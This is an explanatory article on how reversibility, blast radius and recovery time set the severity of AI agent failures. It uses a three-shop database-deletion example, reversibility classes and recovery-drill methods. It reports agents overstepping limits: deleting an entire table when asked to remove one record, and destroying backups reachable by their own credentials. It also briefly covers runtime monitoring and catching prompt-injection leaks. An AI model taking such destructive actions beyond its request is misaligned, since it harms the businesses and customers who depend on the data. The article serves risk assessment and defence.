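# How reversibility, blast radius and recovery time determine the severity of AI agent failures

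## Why the immediate loss does not show how bad a failure is

The severity of a failure is the total harm it causes until recovery ends. AI agents are software that edits files, changes databases and makes payments by itself. The damage visible right after an agent makes a mistake is often a poor measure of severity. Agents at two companies can make the same mistake and destroy the same data, yet one company recovers within hours and the other closes. The difference depends on whether anyone can undo the effect (reversibility), how many systems and people it reaches (blast radius) and how long the repair takes (recovery time).

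An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal that a person gives it. The model picks a step, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. Each action is a tool call, such as editing a file, running a command or sending a message. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, those that directly edit files, run code or execute transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

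When a chatbot gets something wrong, it produces a bad sentence that the reader can discard. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) call this an informational failure and an agent's failure an operational one, because the effects of an agent's actions outlast the conversation. In one of their examples, documented by Microsoft's AI Red Team, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a single record and the agent deletes the entire database table. The user can tell the agent that it misunderstood, but that does not restore the table.

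For rating purposes, a failure is an action by an agent whose effects its user or operator did not want. Not every alarming report describes one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where researchers proved that harm was possible. A rater can measure the consequences of realised harm but can only estimate what might have happened in the case of a demonstration.

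Severity is also separate from frequency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores harm only over the tasks in which an agent broke a rule, weighting low-severity violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and high ones at 1. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look fine on average. Its scheme places an unintended deletion at the high end of the scale and a harmless sorting error at the low end, but some deletions are less severe than others.

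### One deletion in three shops

Suppose that a bookshop, a tea shop and a bicycle shop each use an agent to tidy their database of online orders. At 09:00 each owner asks the agent to remove one test order, and each agent deletes the whole table of 10,000 orders. At 09:01 the order screens in all three shops are empty. The immediate loss, meaning the damage present when the mistaken action finishes and before any recovery, is the same in each shop.

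The bookshop's database keeps a log of every change and stores it under a separate account. An engineer replays the log up to the second before the deletion, and by 09:20 all 10,000 orders are back.

The tea shop has only a backup from midnight. (The US standards agency NIST defines a backup as "a copy of files and programs made to facilitate recovery if necessary" in its contingency planning guide for federal systems.) Staff need six hours to find the copy, load it, check it and reconnect the shop's other software. At 15:00 they have every order up to midnight, but they are missing the 300 orders that came in overnight and any edits made to older orders since midnight. If a customer corrected a delivery address at 08:00, the order has the wrong address again.

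The bicycle shop had backups as good as the bookshop's, but kept them under the account the agent used. The agent deleted them along with the table. The owner had nothing to restore and spent the following weeks asking customers to forward their confirmation emails.

| | Bookshop | Tea shop | Bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss | 10,000 orders | 10,000 orders | 10,000 orders |
| Recovery point | 09:00 | midnight | none |
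| Recovery time | 20 minutes | 6 hours | never |
| Residual loss | none | 300 orders and the night's edits | 10,000 orders, less what customers can supply |

Strictly speaking, the bicycle shop's immediate loss was larger, because its backups were lost too. But nobody needs a backup until there is something to restore, so this extra loss disrupted no work at 09:01. An owner looking at the order screen would not have noticed it.

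The recovery point is the moment of the latest usable saved state, and any work done after it is lost. The recovery time runs from the start of the harm until a stated level of function or data is back, so it depends on the level chosen. The bicycle shop could take new orders in an empty table within minutes, so its recovery time for selling is short, but its recovery time for the old orders is infinite. The residual loss is whatever remains lost once recovery has ended.

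Planners use similar terms for recovery targets. A recovery point objective is the moment to which an organisation must be able to recover its data, and a recovery time objective is the longest a system may stay down before the effect on everything that relies on it becomes unacceptable. The tea shop could have set a recovery time objective of one hour, and its recovery would still have taken six. Whether six hours is bad depends on the business. In an invented example from NIST, an organisation can go 72 hours without processing invoices but only 30 without preparing a report.

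Rollback, undo, restoration and compensation mean different things. A rollback returns a system to a saved earlier state, as the bookshop and the tea shop did. An undo reverses one action and leaves everything done since in place. If the bookshop had noticed the deletion at noon, a rollback to 09:00 would also have erased the morning's new orders. Restoration returns the affected thing to its exact earlier state, by either method. Compensation makes up for an effect without erasing it, as when the tea shop writes to its overnight customers, refunds them and offers a discount on a new order.

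*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five reversibility classes and sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party responsible must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The three shops differ only in whether a full record survived. If the agents had emailed the order tables to a stranger instead of deleting them, even a complete backup would not have helped any of the shops. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives, so they do not treat reversibility as a replacement for severity.

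*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) defines blast radius as the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within an action's scope. This is the potential blast radius, which includes everything a mistake could reach given the agent's permissions and the systems that depend on what it touches. The realised blast radius is what a particular failure affected. The bicycle shop's agent had a larger potential blast radius than the bookshop's because its permissions covered the backups, and that difference alone turned a nuisance into a permanent loss. The dimensions are therefore not independent, since blast radius can determine whether a failure is reversible.

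The realised blast radius can also grow during a slow repair. Suppose the warehouses print their packing lists from the order table and a courier calls at 14:00. The gap barely affects the bookshop's warehouse. The tea shop's warehouse misses the courier, so people who ordered days earlier get their parcels late, even though their records were never at risk. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents respond to risk, separates direct reach from reach through dependencies. Its "scale" counts the entities an action touches directly, and its "system dependency" covers how far others rely on the affected component, as when a whole company relies on a shared email template. It treats both as separate from the harmfulness of the action's direct output.

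### The curve of function over time

Engineers who study power grids, transport and other infrastructure draw a disruption as a curve of performance over time. Performance starts at its normal level, drops, stays low for a while, then climbs back and settles. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) describes the two standard shapes, the resilience triangle and the more general resilience trapezoid, which allows for a plateau at the bottom. Performance need not return to its original level. *Toward Models of Impact and Recovery of the US Western Grid* (2022), on earthquake damage, describes a system that enters a new steady state after restoration, probably at a different level from before.

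We can compare the shops by the share of the 10,000 orders that staff can look up. At the bookshop, this share falls from 100% to zero at 09:00 and is back at 100% at 09:20. At the tea shop, it stays at zero until 15:00 and then settles at 97%. At the bicycle shop, it falls to zero and stays there, except for any orders recovered from the forwarded emails.

Each dimension determines a different part of the curve. Blast radius sets how deep the drop is and how many curves there are, since the warehouse and the customer service desk each have their own. Recovery time sets how long the line stays down. Reversibility sets the level at which it settles, and the gap between that level and the old one is the permanent shortfall. The immediate loss is only the bottom of the drop at 09:01, a point that all three curves share.

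*Do we practice what we preach?* (Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte, 2024) lists the usual ways to measure severity from such a curve: the loss of performance against the earlier level, the slope of the climb, and the area under the line over the whole disruption. The area is easiest to measure in lost hours of full function. In the first 24 hours, the bookshop loses a third of an hour. The tea shop loses 6 hours plus 3% of the remaining 18, for a total of 6.54. The bicycle shop loses all 24 if no emails come back. Over a week, the bookshop's loss is still a third of an hour, but the tea shop's rises to 10.86 hours and the bicycle shop's to 168. A permanent shortfall adds to the area for as long as it is measured, so the figure means little unless the window is stated. Strzoda and colleagues argue more generally that every summary measure depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between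 stages, and that boundaries drawn by hand are hard for others to reproduce.

A curve describes one event and one response to it, so, as Halekotte and colleagues stress, it shows little about a system's general ability to cope. The bookshop's twenty minutes are good evidence of how it copes with deleted tables, but almost no evidence of how it would cope with leaked ones.

### When someone has to catch the failure as it happens

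Some organisations have begun to use these ideas to decide how closely to watch an agent before anything goes wrong. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* covers automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a person. The framework was published in September 2025 and written by people from companies, universities and civil society groups. It bases an agent's need for such a monitor on three factors.

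Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for an agent that handles sensitive financial data or works in a setting that affects people's health, and low for one that schedules meetings. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct a failure after the agent has acted. Irreversible actions in the framework include financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications. Work in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, counts as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools and remembers things between sessions has more affordances than one that follows a fixed workflow, and its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade.

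The shops show why reversibility belongs on that list. An alarm at 09:01 would have helped the tea shop start its six-hour repair promptly, but it could not have recovered the overnight orders. It would not have helped the bicycle shop, where only a check before the tool call could have saved the data. Partnership on AI therefore recommends layered controls before an action, during it and across steps. It acknowledges that monitoring can cost about as much as deploying the agent, and that badly tuned monitors may overwhelm the people who read the alerts. So Srikumar, who led the framework, and Nguyen argued in July 2026 that companies should focus monitoring where the risk is highest. They also said that mature tools for monitoring agents at scale do not yet exist.

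The framework does not line up exactly with the three dimensions. Affordances largely determine the potential blast radius, stakes are closer to the gravity of the harm, and recovery time has no separate heading. The entry for deleted data is better read as a default than as a fact about deletion, as the bookshop's twenty-minute recovery shows. A default is reasonable in a tool for deciding in advance which agents to watch, but someone rating a past failure can look at the actual recovery.

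### Consequences, not fault

Reversibility, blast radius and recovery time describe what happened to the orders, not whose fault it was or whether anyone meant it. The tea shop's curve would look the same whether the agent misread the request, an attacker planted an instruction in a customer's message, or the owner typed the wrong table name.

Kumar and colleagues record outcome separately from cause for much the same reason. Their registry holds 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, and in 87 of them a real party suffered a real consequence. A failure is clearly not mild just because there was no attacker. The proportion is weak evidence of how often such failures cause harm, because the registry collects public disclosures, and an agent's harmless slip seldom becomes public. Kumar and colleagues also describe agent failures as system failures, in which the model's behaviour combines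 with its credentials and the authority people have delegated to it. The bookshop's agent and the bicycle shop's agent made the same error, and the person who put the backups under the agent's account made the other one.

Rating schemes sometimes mix how bad the consequences are with how the failure came about. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates agent failures by the scope of possible harm, its reversibility, how autonomously the agent was acting, and whether anyone could have detected the problem before harm occurred, though it labels the ratings as its authors' own illustrative judgements. The first two criteria are about consequences and the last two are about how the failure came about, so two deletions with identical results could get different ratings because only one agent had a supervisor. That difference matters a great deal for deciding what to fix or who should pay, but the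 customers are missing the same orders in both cases.

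## Classifying an action by whether its effects can be undone

A rater judges an action's reversibility by working out what it would take to restore the earlier state. Database engineers developed most of the ideas for this long before AI agents existed, because their systems had to clean up after programs that crashed halfway through.

### Actions that no database can take back

The basic unit is the transaction, a group of actions in which either all take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, the system takes money from one account and adds it to another. If the program crashes in between, the system reads the old balance from a log and restores it.

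*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. The system can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, if the transaction fails. Real actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, cannot be undone. Gray also gives the example of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string was a log that let him reverse his entry but not his killing of the Minotaur.

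Gray's rule was to delay real actions, which are hard or impossible to undo. The system writes the intended action to a log and carries it out only when the transaction commits, so a cash machine pays out after everything else has succeeded. An AI agent that e-mails the customer before checking the order breaks this rule.

A mistake found after a transaction has committed can only be corrected by another transaction, such as a second payment to someone who was underpaid. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to the bookkeeper's rule of adding a correcting entry rather than altering the books. It may reverse little of the original effect. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, suggests that the compensation for firing a missile could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". Gray also used the missile example in an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's,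 along with a hole drilled in metal.

Compensation became a general method with the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in *SAGAS* (1987) to stop long transactions from tying up a database and delaying short ones. A saga is a long transaction split into a sequence of smaller ones, with other work allowed to run in between. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions run to amend what was done so far.

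Gray had already described the same problem with a travel agent who books a flight, a car and a hotel with different companies. If the customer cancels, the agent cannot erase the airline's booking and has to run a cancellation. Gray proposed that each step return the details of its own compensating transaction, to be logged in case the trip falls through. If all else failed, the compensating transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". But outsiders can see the half-finished trip before anyone cancels it. The airline may have turned another passenger away in the meantime, and the cancellation does nothing for that passenger.

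An AI agent's task looks a lot like the travel agent's, except that the model picks its steps as it goes, so some of them may have no compensating step prepared in advance.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi apply this thinking to single tool calls, using five classes. They classify each call together with its arguments, the actor making it and the environment, assuming that the call does what was requested.

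| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changed no outside state | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that the actor controls and no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
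| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unbounded effort. Also covers any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or destroyed data | Never act alone |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration: the record, the authority and no outside exposure. An audit log that lists every deleted order supplies the record, but it does not authorize anyone to restore the orders or stop a courier from acting on an empty packing list.

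A rater can find the class by asking these questions in order.

1. Did the call change anything outside the agent? If not, it is R0.
2. Did an outsider receive something they were not supposed to have, or did the call destroy something with no surviving copy? If so, it is R4.
3. Did it change someone's access, a credential, the availability of a service or something physical? If so, it is at least R3.
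4. Do all three conditions for exact restoration hold? If so, it is R1.
5. Is there a known further action, at a cost someone can state in advance, that leaves things acceptable? If so, it is R2.
6. If a person or an outside process could still repair it, it is R3. If nobody could, it is R4.

Most calls have more than one effect, so the rater answers the questions for each one and gives the call the highest resulting class. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) give the standard reason in *When Agents Act Unwatched*: a rollback can restore a code repository while a message the agent sent along the way remains public.

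The classification also depends on who counts as the actor. When the bookshop's agent deleted the order table, an engineer replayed the log to restore it. The deletion is R3 if the actor is the agent, which could not have replayed the log itself, and R1 if the actor is the shop. The agent is the right choice when deciding what it may do unsupervised, but the shop is usually better for rating a failure afterwards, because the harm depends on what the shop could repair.

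### Six calls, from a file read to a leaked list

**Reading a file** is R0, provided that the tool does nothing else. A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it only reads. An AI assistant recommended R0 for a tool that searches within a web page, but Waghmare and Sufi later found that the assistant had missed an option to save the results to a file. They also refuse to treat a database command as harmless just because it begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for a query, since a query can call functions that do more than read.

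A read can also change the class of later calls. Once an agent has read something, the session guard in Waghmare and Sufi's software reclassifies as R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could tie a successful attack to a specific action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that requires approval only for writes would have caught 18. The guard also made nine extra requests over 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional catches came from treating the fetching of a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that choice.

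Editing a saved file is R1 if someone has confirmed, before the edit, that a copy exists and that the actor can restore the file from it. If the copy fails, the edit gets the class it would have without one. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, that class was R4, and the edit did not go ahead. The copy covers only the file, so if saving it also sends an automatic email or publishes a web page, those effects need their own class.

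Waghmare and Sufi's registry classifies creating a database table as R2 rather than R1, even though the agent can delete the table again. In SQLite, a common database program, deleting a table that numbers its own rows leaves behind a small, empty internal table. Almost nobody would mind, so the result fits R2, which means acceptable but not the same as the earlier state. Deleting an ordinary table leaves nothing like this behind, but the registry gives each tool the class of its broadest effect. A rule can then lower the class for a narrowly defined kind of call.

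**Issuing a refund** is harder to classify. If the agent refunds £80 to the wrong customer, the shop can only get it back by charging that customer again, which needs their agreement, so this is R3. If the payment company lets the shop cancel a pending refund for a known fee, the action is R2 until the refund goes through. A refund can also compensate for another mistake, such as a wrong charge. Waghmare and Sufi warn that being able to refund such a charge does not make it R2. If the charge overdrew the customer's account, the customer has costs that the refund does not cover.

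Revoking a login is R3 even if an administrator can restore it in a minute. Waghmare and Sufi put every change to access in this class, and they acknowledge that R3 therefore mixes recoveries that need another person with a blanket caution about access and availability. When rating a past failure, it is best to keep the class at R3 and record the one-minute lockout under recovery time.

**E-mailing a customer list** to an outside address is R4. Deleting the stored message does not undo the disclosure, because the recipient may have read it, and Waghmare and Sufi do not allow an operator to lower the class of a call that discloses something. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, instead count a sent e-mail as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. That works for a wrong meeting time but not for a list of names and addresses. R4 is the safer class to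 assign in advance, when nobody knows what the agent will write. Once the e-mail has been sent, it can be classified by its content.

These examples assume that the rater knows whether a copy existed and who could restore it, but outsiders often don't. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers and technical or policy documents about agents. Recovery mechanisms were clearly visible in only two of them, while the way agents reach their tools was clearly visible in 40. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the typical public account probably has even less detail about recovery. The study measured only what the documents disclose, and many of the systems may have good backups. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any call it does not recognise as R4. That makes sense before an action, when a wrong rating only means asking a person an unnecessary question. In a rating of a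 past failure, it would make every poorly documented incident look irreversible, so "R1 if the backup was usable, otherwise R4" is a more accurate entry.

### How far to trust a label

Waghmare and Sufi's registry classifies 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. The counts are 333 tools at R0, 31 at R1, 18 at R2, 39 at R3 and 115 at R4. More than half of the tools that can change anything are R4. These classes describe what each tool can do at its broadest, so they are weak evidence of how often agents take irreversible actions.

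MCP tools can also carry labels, called annotations, which developers use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or open-world, meaning that it deals with things outside a closed system. Waghmare and Sufi used these annotations to assign classes. They classed read-only tools as R0 and all other open-world tools as R4. Of the rest, they classed destructive tools as R3 and non-destructive ones as R1.

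The two sources disagreed on 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared, or 24.5%. The developers' labels gave the higher class for 85 tools and the lower one for 33. Two features of the translation explain many of these disagreements. It never assigns R2, so the sources had to disagree on all 13 comparable tools that the other source classed as R2. The developers' labels also gave R4 for 81 of the 85 tools they classed higher, and the translation reserves R4 for open-world tools. A developer who marks a tool as open-world may mean only that it connects to an outside service.

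The 33 cases in the other direction matter more for safety. They include ten tools that developers marked read-only but that are rated R4 in the registry. If agents need approval from R2 upwards, relying on the developers' labels would skip approval for 20 tools that need it under the registry's ratings, and require it for 41 that don't. This doesn't show which source is right, because the registry's ratings are draft judgements made with AI assistance.

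Sufi, Waghmare's co-author, reviewed a sample of 150 tools, gave 148 of them a class and declined to rate two for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The review was not independent, so it does not show that the registry is right about half the time. An AI system proposed the class for 139 of the 148 tools, and Sufi then approved the proposals in batches. A reviewer who sees a suggested answer first tends to be pulled towards it, and the suggestions contained at least one known error. To measure agreement between people, several raters would have to work separately, without seeing any proposal. Waghmare and Sufi planned a three-person version but did not carry it out, so they report no agreement statistic.

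The sample also distorts the overall rate because it includes every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. These two classes make up only 9% of the registry's tools, and they are where the ratings diverged most.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

In the two classes at the ends of the scale, 58 of 68 ratings match, compared with 17 of 80 in the three middle classes. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the overall match from 51% to about 74%. The more useful finding is that the review moved 30 of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable (R1) to other classes, with 15 going to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4.

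Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to unstated assumptions about who could see a change, who could perform the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. For example, an agent might edit a shared document in software that notifies everyone who follows it. The registry's ratings cover only the edit, not incidental notifications. A reviewer who counts the notifications will say that outsiders have seen the change, which rules out R1. Raters who disagree about a middle class should therefore compare these assumptions before arguing about the label. In separate tests, Waghmare and Sufi tried the recoveries themselves and found that even a documented undo can fall short.

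### Measuring degrees of reversibility

Classes are too coarse for some comparisons. The tea shop lost its customers' overnight edits, and no copy of them survives. The bicycle shop lost 10,000 orders. Both deletions are R4 because the worst effect sets the class. Researchers have proposed numerical measures instead, though for different purposes.

Zhai and colleagues wanted to know how easily an agent can change course when its user has second thoughts halfway through a task. They sort actions into four types, modelled on sagas: idempotent (I), which here means that the action leaves the outside world unchanged, reversible (R), compensable (K) and irreversible (X). The reversibility ratio of a task T is

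$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of available tools in I or R}}{\text{number of available tools}}$$

An agent that can search flights, edit a draft itinerary, book a hotel and settle a payment has two of its four tools in the safe types, so its ratio ρ is 0.5. The ratio is easy to calculate before the task starts, but it depends on which tools the agent has, not how often it uses them. If this agent searches flights 50 times and pays once, only one of its 51 actions is irreversible, and the ratio is still 0.5. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n actions should contain at least (1 − ρ)n actions outside the safe types, which would be 25 or 26 here. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

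They tested the ratio on three simulated office tasks: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3. They varied which costly tools were available and interrupted the agent with a change of plan that contradicted something it had already done. A separate copy of the same model then scored the results from 1 to 5. One tested method undoes work back to the first action that conflicts with the new plan. The table compares it with an agent that knew about the change from the start.

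| Reversibility ratio | Knew from the start | Undid to the first conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

Late changes lowered scores slightly when every tool was safe and clearly more when some were not. Below a safe-tool ratio of 1.0, however, the drop did not grow as the ratio fell, and even the agent with full knowledge did worse on the low-ratio tasks. This suggests that whether an agent has any unsafe tools matters more than what fraction of its tools are unsafe. The scores also measure how well the work fitted the new plan, and all the tools were simulated, so the scores can't be used to judge how much harm a mistake does.

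Relative reachability grades what an action has done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, designed it as a penalty for AI systems that learn by trial and error, to discourage them from breaking things on the way to a goal. It rests on a score R(x; y) for how easily the system can get from state x to state y. The score is 1 if it is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, each step on the way multiplies the score by a discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9 a state two steps away scores 0.81. The penalty compares the current state, s<sub>t</sub>, with a baseline state, s′<sub>t</sub>:

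$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

S is the set of all possible states. The formula averages how much harder each state has become to reach, ignoring any that have become easier to reach.

A folder with one file has two possible states, "present" and "deleted". Deleting the file takes one step, the discount factor is 0.9, and the baseline is the state with no deletion. If the agent can restore the file from a backup in one step, the score for reaching "present" drops from 1 to 0.9 after the deletion. "Deleted" has become easier to reach, so it counts as zero, and the penalty is (0.1 + 0) / 2 = 0.05. Without a backup, the score for "present" drops from 1 to 0, and the penalty is 0.5. If the restore takes ten steps, the score for "present" drops to about 0.35, and the penalty is roughly 0.33 if we leave the intermediate states out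 of the average. Slower recovery therefore moves the penalty towards that of an irreversible deletion, whereas the five classes account for slow recovery only through the broad category of R3.

If the folder holds three files, with no backups and no discounting, there are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all of them at the start. Deleting one file makes four of them permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Deleting two files gives 0.75, and deleting all three gives 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in all three cases. Krakovna and colleagues object to that measure because it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, so a system that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

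Krakovna and colleagues' own measure has a milder form of the same problem. In the folder example, the penalty for deleting k files is 1 − 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which is already 0.999 for ten files and hardly higher for a hundred. The measure also treats all states as equally valuable, so losing a tax return gets the same penalty as losing a shopping list. They suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but leave that to later work.

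Relative reachability was tested in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can still move it afterwards. After either push, the agent can't return to the exact starting position, because it is on the other side of the box. Agents trained with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner, while those trained with relative reachability took the longer route.

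The measured damage also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry diner, systems penalised for any departure from the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. They stopped doing this when each state was compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. The same comparison applies when rating a failure. If the tea shop's software clears out abandoned baskets at 10:00 every day, the baskets that vanished at 09:00 are not part of the agent's damage by the afternoon, because they would have been gone anyway. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road it means a crash, so a driving system would get no penalty for spilling the coffee, which the crash would have spilled anyway.

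Nobody can calculate relative reachability for a real company. The exact version needs a score for every pair of states and a simulator to work out the baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is not practical for anything more complex than a gridworld. A rater can still ask which states the business could have reached without the mistake but cannot reach now. For the tea shop, these are the states in which it still has the night's edits. For the bicycle shop, they include nearly every state involving an existing customer.

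### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. It analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to run their own agents on Claude models. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

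Claude classified each call from the instructions and conversation around it. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept its staff from inspecting the calls directly. Claude also couldn't see the systems the calls acted on, so it could have judged a deletion final when a backup existed, or an edit harmless when it had overwritten the only copy. The classifications therefore show only how reversible each action appeared.

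Other features of the sample affect the share more predictably. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files dozens of times in one task. Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives such work extra weight, which probably lowers the share. Some calls came from tests with no real stakes, which Anthropic could not separate out. The data cover only late 2025 to early 2026, when agents were just beginning to spread beyond programming. Companies that use agents mainly for customer service or payments can expect a higher share.

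The 0.8% is also consistent with the registry, where 21% of tools are R4. The registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents call it, and rates it by its broadest effect, while Anthropic counted calls. The two may also define irreversible differently.

A small share of actions can cause most of the harm. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, eight of them irreversible, and gets 1% of each kind wrong. On average, it makes 9.92 reversible mistakes and 0.08 irreversible ones. If a reversible mistake costs £10 of someone's time and an irreversible one costs £5,000, the expected losses are £99 and £400. The irreversible calls are 0.8% of the total but cause 80% of the expected loss, even without giving extra weight to permanent harm. With these shares and equal error rates, the two kinds of mistake contribute equally when an irreversible one costs 124 times as much as a reversible one. An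 irreversible mistake such as leaking a customer list easily costs more than that, but sending an e-mail with a typing error does not.

Agents also vary widely around this average. An agent that only edits code on a test machine may never take an irreversible action, while one that answers customers takes one every time it sends a reply.

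## Testing whether backups, rollback and undo work

Classes R1 to R3 all assume that somebody can repair the effect, but often the only evidence is a remark that there is a backup or an undo button. At 08:59, the owner of the bicycle shop could truthfully have said that the shop had backups, but a rater needs a test result, such as "on Tuesday an engineer loaded the midnight copy into an empty database in 40 minutes, and 9,700 of the 10,000 orders were there".

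Waghmare and Sufi argue that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. Besides the record, authority and lack of outside exposure that R1 requires, they ask for a verified recovery path and protection for later work. A recovery drill checks most of this before anything goes wrong.

### The recovery drill

1. Find the saved state. List everything the agent can change and look for each item in the copy. A backup of the order table is no help if the agent overwrites the delivery rates and nobody copies those. Open the copy as well, because a nightly job can produce empty files for months before anyone notices.
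2. Check that the agent's credentials cannot destroy it. Put a dummy file next to the real backups, log in as the agent and try to delete it. The attempt should fail. Then check whether the agent can change its own permissions or close the account that holds the backups, since either would get around the refusal.
3. Check its age. Look at the newest copy and the oldest one.
4. Restore it. Load the copy into a separate, empty system so that the drill can't overwrite live data. The person who would do this in an emergency should do it now, with the access they would have then, and write down when they start and finish.
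5. Compare the result with the original. Decide beforehand what has to match.
6. Confirm that later legitimate work survived. On a test copy, make the agent's mistake on purpose, then have a colleague change something near it and something far from it. Run the recovery and look for both changes.

The age of the newest copy determines how much work a failure can destroy. The tea shop took 300 orders between midnight and 09:00. At that rate, if it made a copy every hour, a deletion would lose about 33 orders at worst and 17 on average. The age of the oldest copy matters when a mistake goes unnoticed. Suppose the shop keeps seven nightly copies and an agent corrupts the address field. If the first complaint arrives ten days later, all seven copies will contain the corrupted addresses.

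Counting records is a weak way to check a restored backup. If the tea shop restores its midnight copy in a drill at 09:00 and counts 9,700 orders instead of 10,000, it can see that 300 are missing. It can't tell from the count that a customer's corrected address has reverted to the old, wrong one. To find that, it has to compare the contents of each row with the live table. A drill is a good time to do this because the live table still exists. After a real deletion, the shop could only compare the restored orders with outside records, such as the payment company's list.

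Drill results also go out of date. If the agent gets a new login the week after the drill, the second step must be repeated, so the claim should include the drill's date.

### When someone has edited the file since

People rarely test the last step, and a recovery that skips it can do new damage. Suppose a shop's customer information page gives the opening hours as 9 to 5 in one paragraph and the delivery charge as £3 in another. An agent changes the charge to £30 by mistake. An hour later, a colleague changes the opening hours to 9 to 6, and then somebody notices the £30. Restoring the page to the version before the agent's edit would correct the charge but also undo the colleague's change.

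Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of reversing an edit like this. Restoring the whole file overwrites the current version with the saved copy. A guarded restore does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, then removes the agent's changes and keeps any that others made afterwards. In the shop's case, restoring the whole file returns the charge to £3 and the hours to 9 to 5, erasing the colleague's correction. The guarded restore makes no change. The merge returns the charge to £3 and keeps the corrected hours of 9 to 6.

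| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Guarded restore | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the file | Original returns | Original returns | Original returns |
| Someone edits a separate paragraph | Later edit lost | Stops, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edits the same line | Later edit lost | Stops, later edit kept | Stops, later edit kept |

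Each cell in the table represents four trials with the same outcome, so the table covers 36 of the 48 trials. In the other 12, the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the edit. When a method stops, the agent's mistake stays in the file until a person fixes it. The merge therefore finished the job in eight of its 12 attempts, compared with four for the guarded restore.

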